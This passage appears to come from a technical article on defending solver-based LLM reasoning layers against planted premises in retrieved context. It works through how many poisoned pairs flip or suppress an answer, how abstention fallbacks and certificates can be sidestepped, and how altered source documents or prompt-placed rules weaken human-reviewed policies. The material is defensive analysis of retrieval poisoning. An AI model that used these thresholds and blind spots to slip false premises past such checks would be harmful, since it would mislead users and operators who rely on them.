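| Planted pairs | Penalty for keeping "mammal" | Penalty for rejecting it | Always answers | Abstains when close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | mammal | mammal |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | mammal | no answer |
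| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | not a mammal | no answer |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | not a mammal | not a mammal |

The attacker now needs four pairs instead of three to produce the false answer, but two are enough to suppress the correct one. This tradeoff is good when a false answer could hurt someone and a person can take over, but poor when the attacker only wants to stop the system from giving a warning.

The effect of an abstention also depends on what the system does next. In CPUNeSy's test on 1,100 medical calculations, DeepSeek withheld 367 answers. When Li, Qiu and colleagues replaced those with the same model's unchecked answers, correct answers rose from 698 to 994, but wrong ones tripled, from 35 to 106. If the context contained planted text, this fallback would give the attacker a second chance without the gate.

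Abstention can also make a system look better than it is. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan point out that a model can avoid contradicting itself by never committing to an answer. They therefore also measure commitment, by adding the probabilities the model gives to a statement and to its negation. A layer's operator similarly needs to report how many questions the layer answered as well as how many it got right.

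### Recording why an answer changed

When outside premises flip an answer, the layer can record which ones were responsible. The simplest test removes one premise at a time and runs the solver again. With three planted pairs against the whale answer, removing any one premise restores the answer, since the remaining two pairs add only 0.8. With four pairs, removing one premise leaves 1.2 and the answer stays wrong, so the test doesn't identify any premise as responsible. A useful log would record the smallest group of premises whose removal restores the original answer, which here means one premise from each of two pairs. A reviewer could then read a couple of statements instead of everything the system retrieved.

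*Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* offers a more formal record, with certificates showing that the chosen answers obey the logical rules. The certificates can also show that no other consistent set of answers gets a higher score from the language model. MaxSAT solvers began producing this second kind of proof only recently, though solvers for plain SAT have long produced checkable proofs, as Berg, Bogaerts and colleagues explain in *Certifying Without Loss of Generality Reasoning in Solution-Improving Maximum Satisfiability*.

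The paper also defines a coherence gap, which is how much of the model's preference the solver had to sacrifice to make the answers consistent, measured in logarithms. Repair distance measures how far the answers had to change, counted here as the number of answers. Suppose a hard rule says that no mammal has gills, and planted text about gills affects the model's probabilities to different degrees:

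| Whale is a mammal | Whale has gills | Certified answers | Coherence gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | mammal, no gills | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | not a mammal, gills | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | not a mammal, gills | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the model on its own would accept both statements, with a combined score of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The best consistent set scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the gap is ln(0.54/0.36), or 0.41. The second row has a large gap, which could prompt an operator to investigate. In the third row, the model fully accepts the planted text. Its answers are wrong but already agree with each other, so both measures are zero. All three rows would get valid certificates, because a certificate covers the solver's work, not whether its inputs are true.

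### Rules that people review in advance

The most direct way to keep out planted rules is to have people approve the rules before the system runs. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks are a deployed example, although they check answers against fixed rules and do not weigh beliefs. The service links each rule to the statements behind it in the customer's document. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a fidelity report that scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS designed the report so that experts in fields such as personnel policy can check the rules without knowing formal logic.

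A reviewer who knows the policy can notice a rule that the company never adopted, which no source check can do. But the scores measure agreement with the document, so a false rule would score well if someone altered the document before the customer uploaded it. In *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, AWS advises customers who prepare a document with a language model to take particular care with rules that the model marked as uncertain or inferred, but a planted rule in plain words would probably get neither mark.

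One bad rule can do a lot of harm because the solver can't reject it. AWS gives the example of a rule that says unconditionally that the employee is eligible for parental leave. The service then treats eligibility as always true and reports any contrary statement as impossible.

An application can use the working draft of the rules instead of a fixed version, so later edits could take effect without a new review. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced automated ways to improve rules with less manual effort. These may correct honest mistakes, but someone still has to read the changes. Reviewing the rules also doesn't catch false facts, such as those in the planted personnel note.

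The rules also need to stay in the solver. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a system for financial questions that generates formal rules in a similar way but puts them in the model's prompt as guidance. In the prompt, the rules are only text, so a planted passage in the same context can weaken their influence on the answer.
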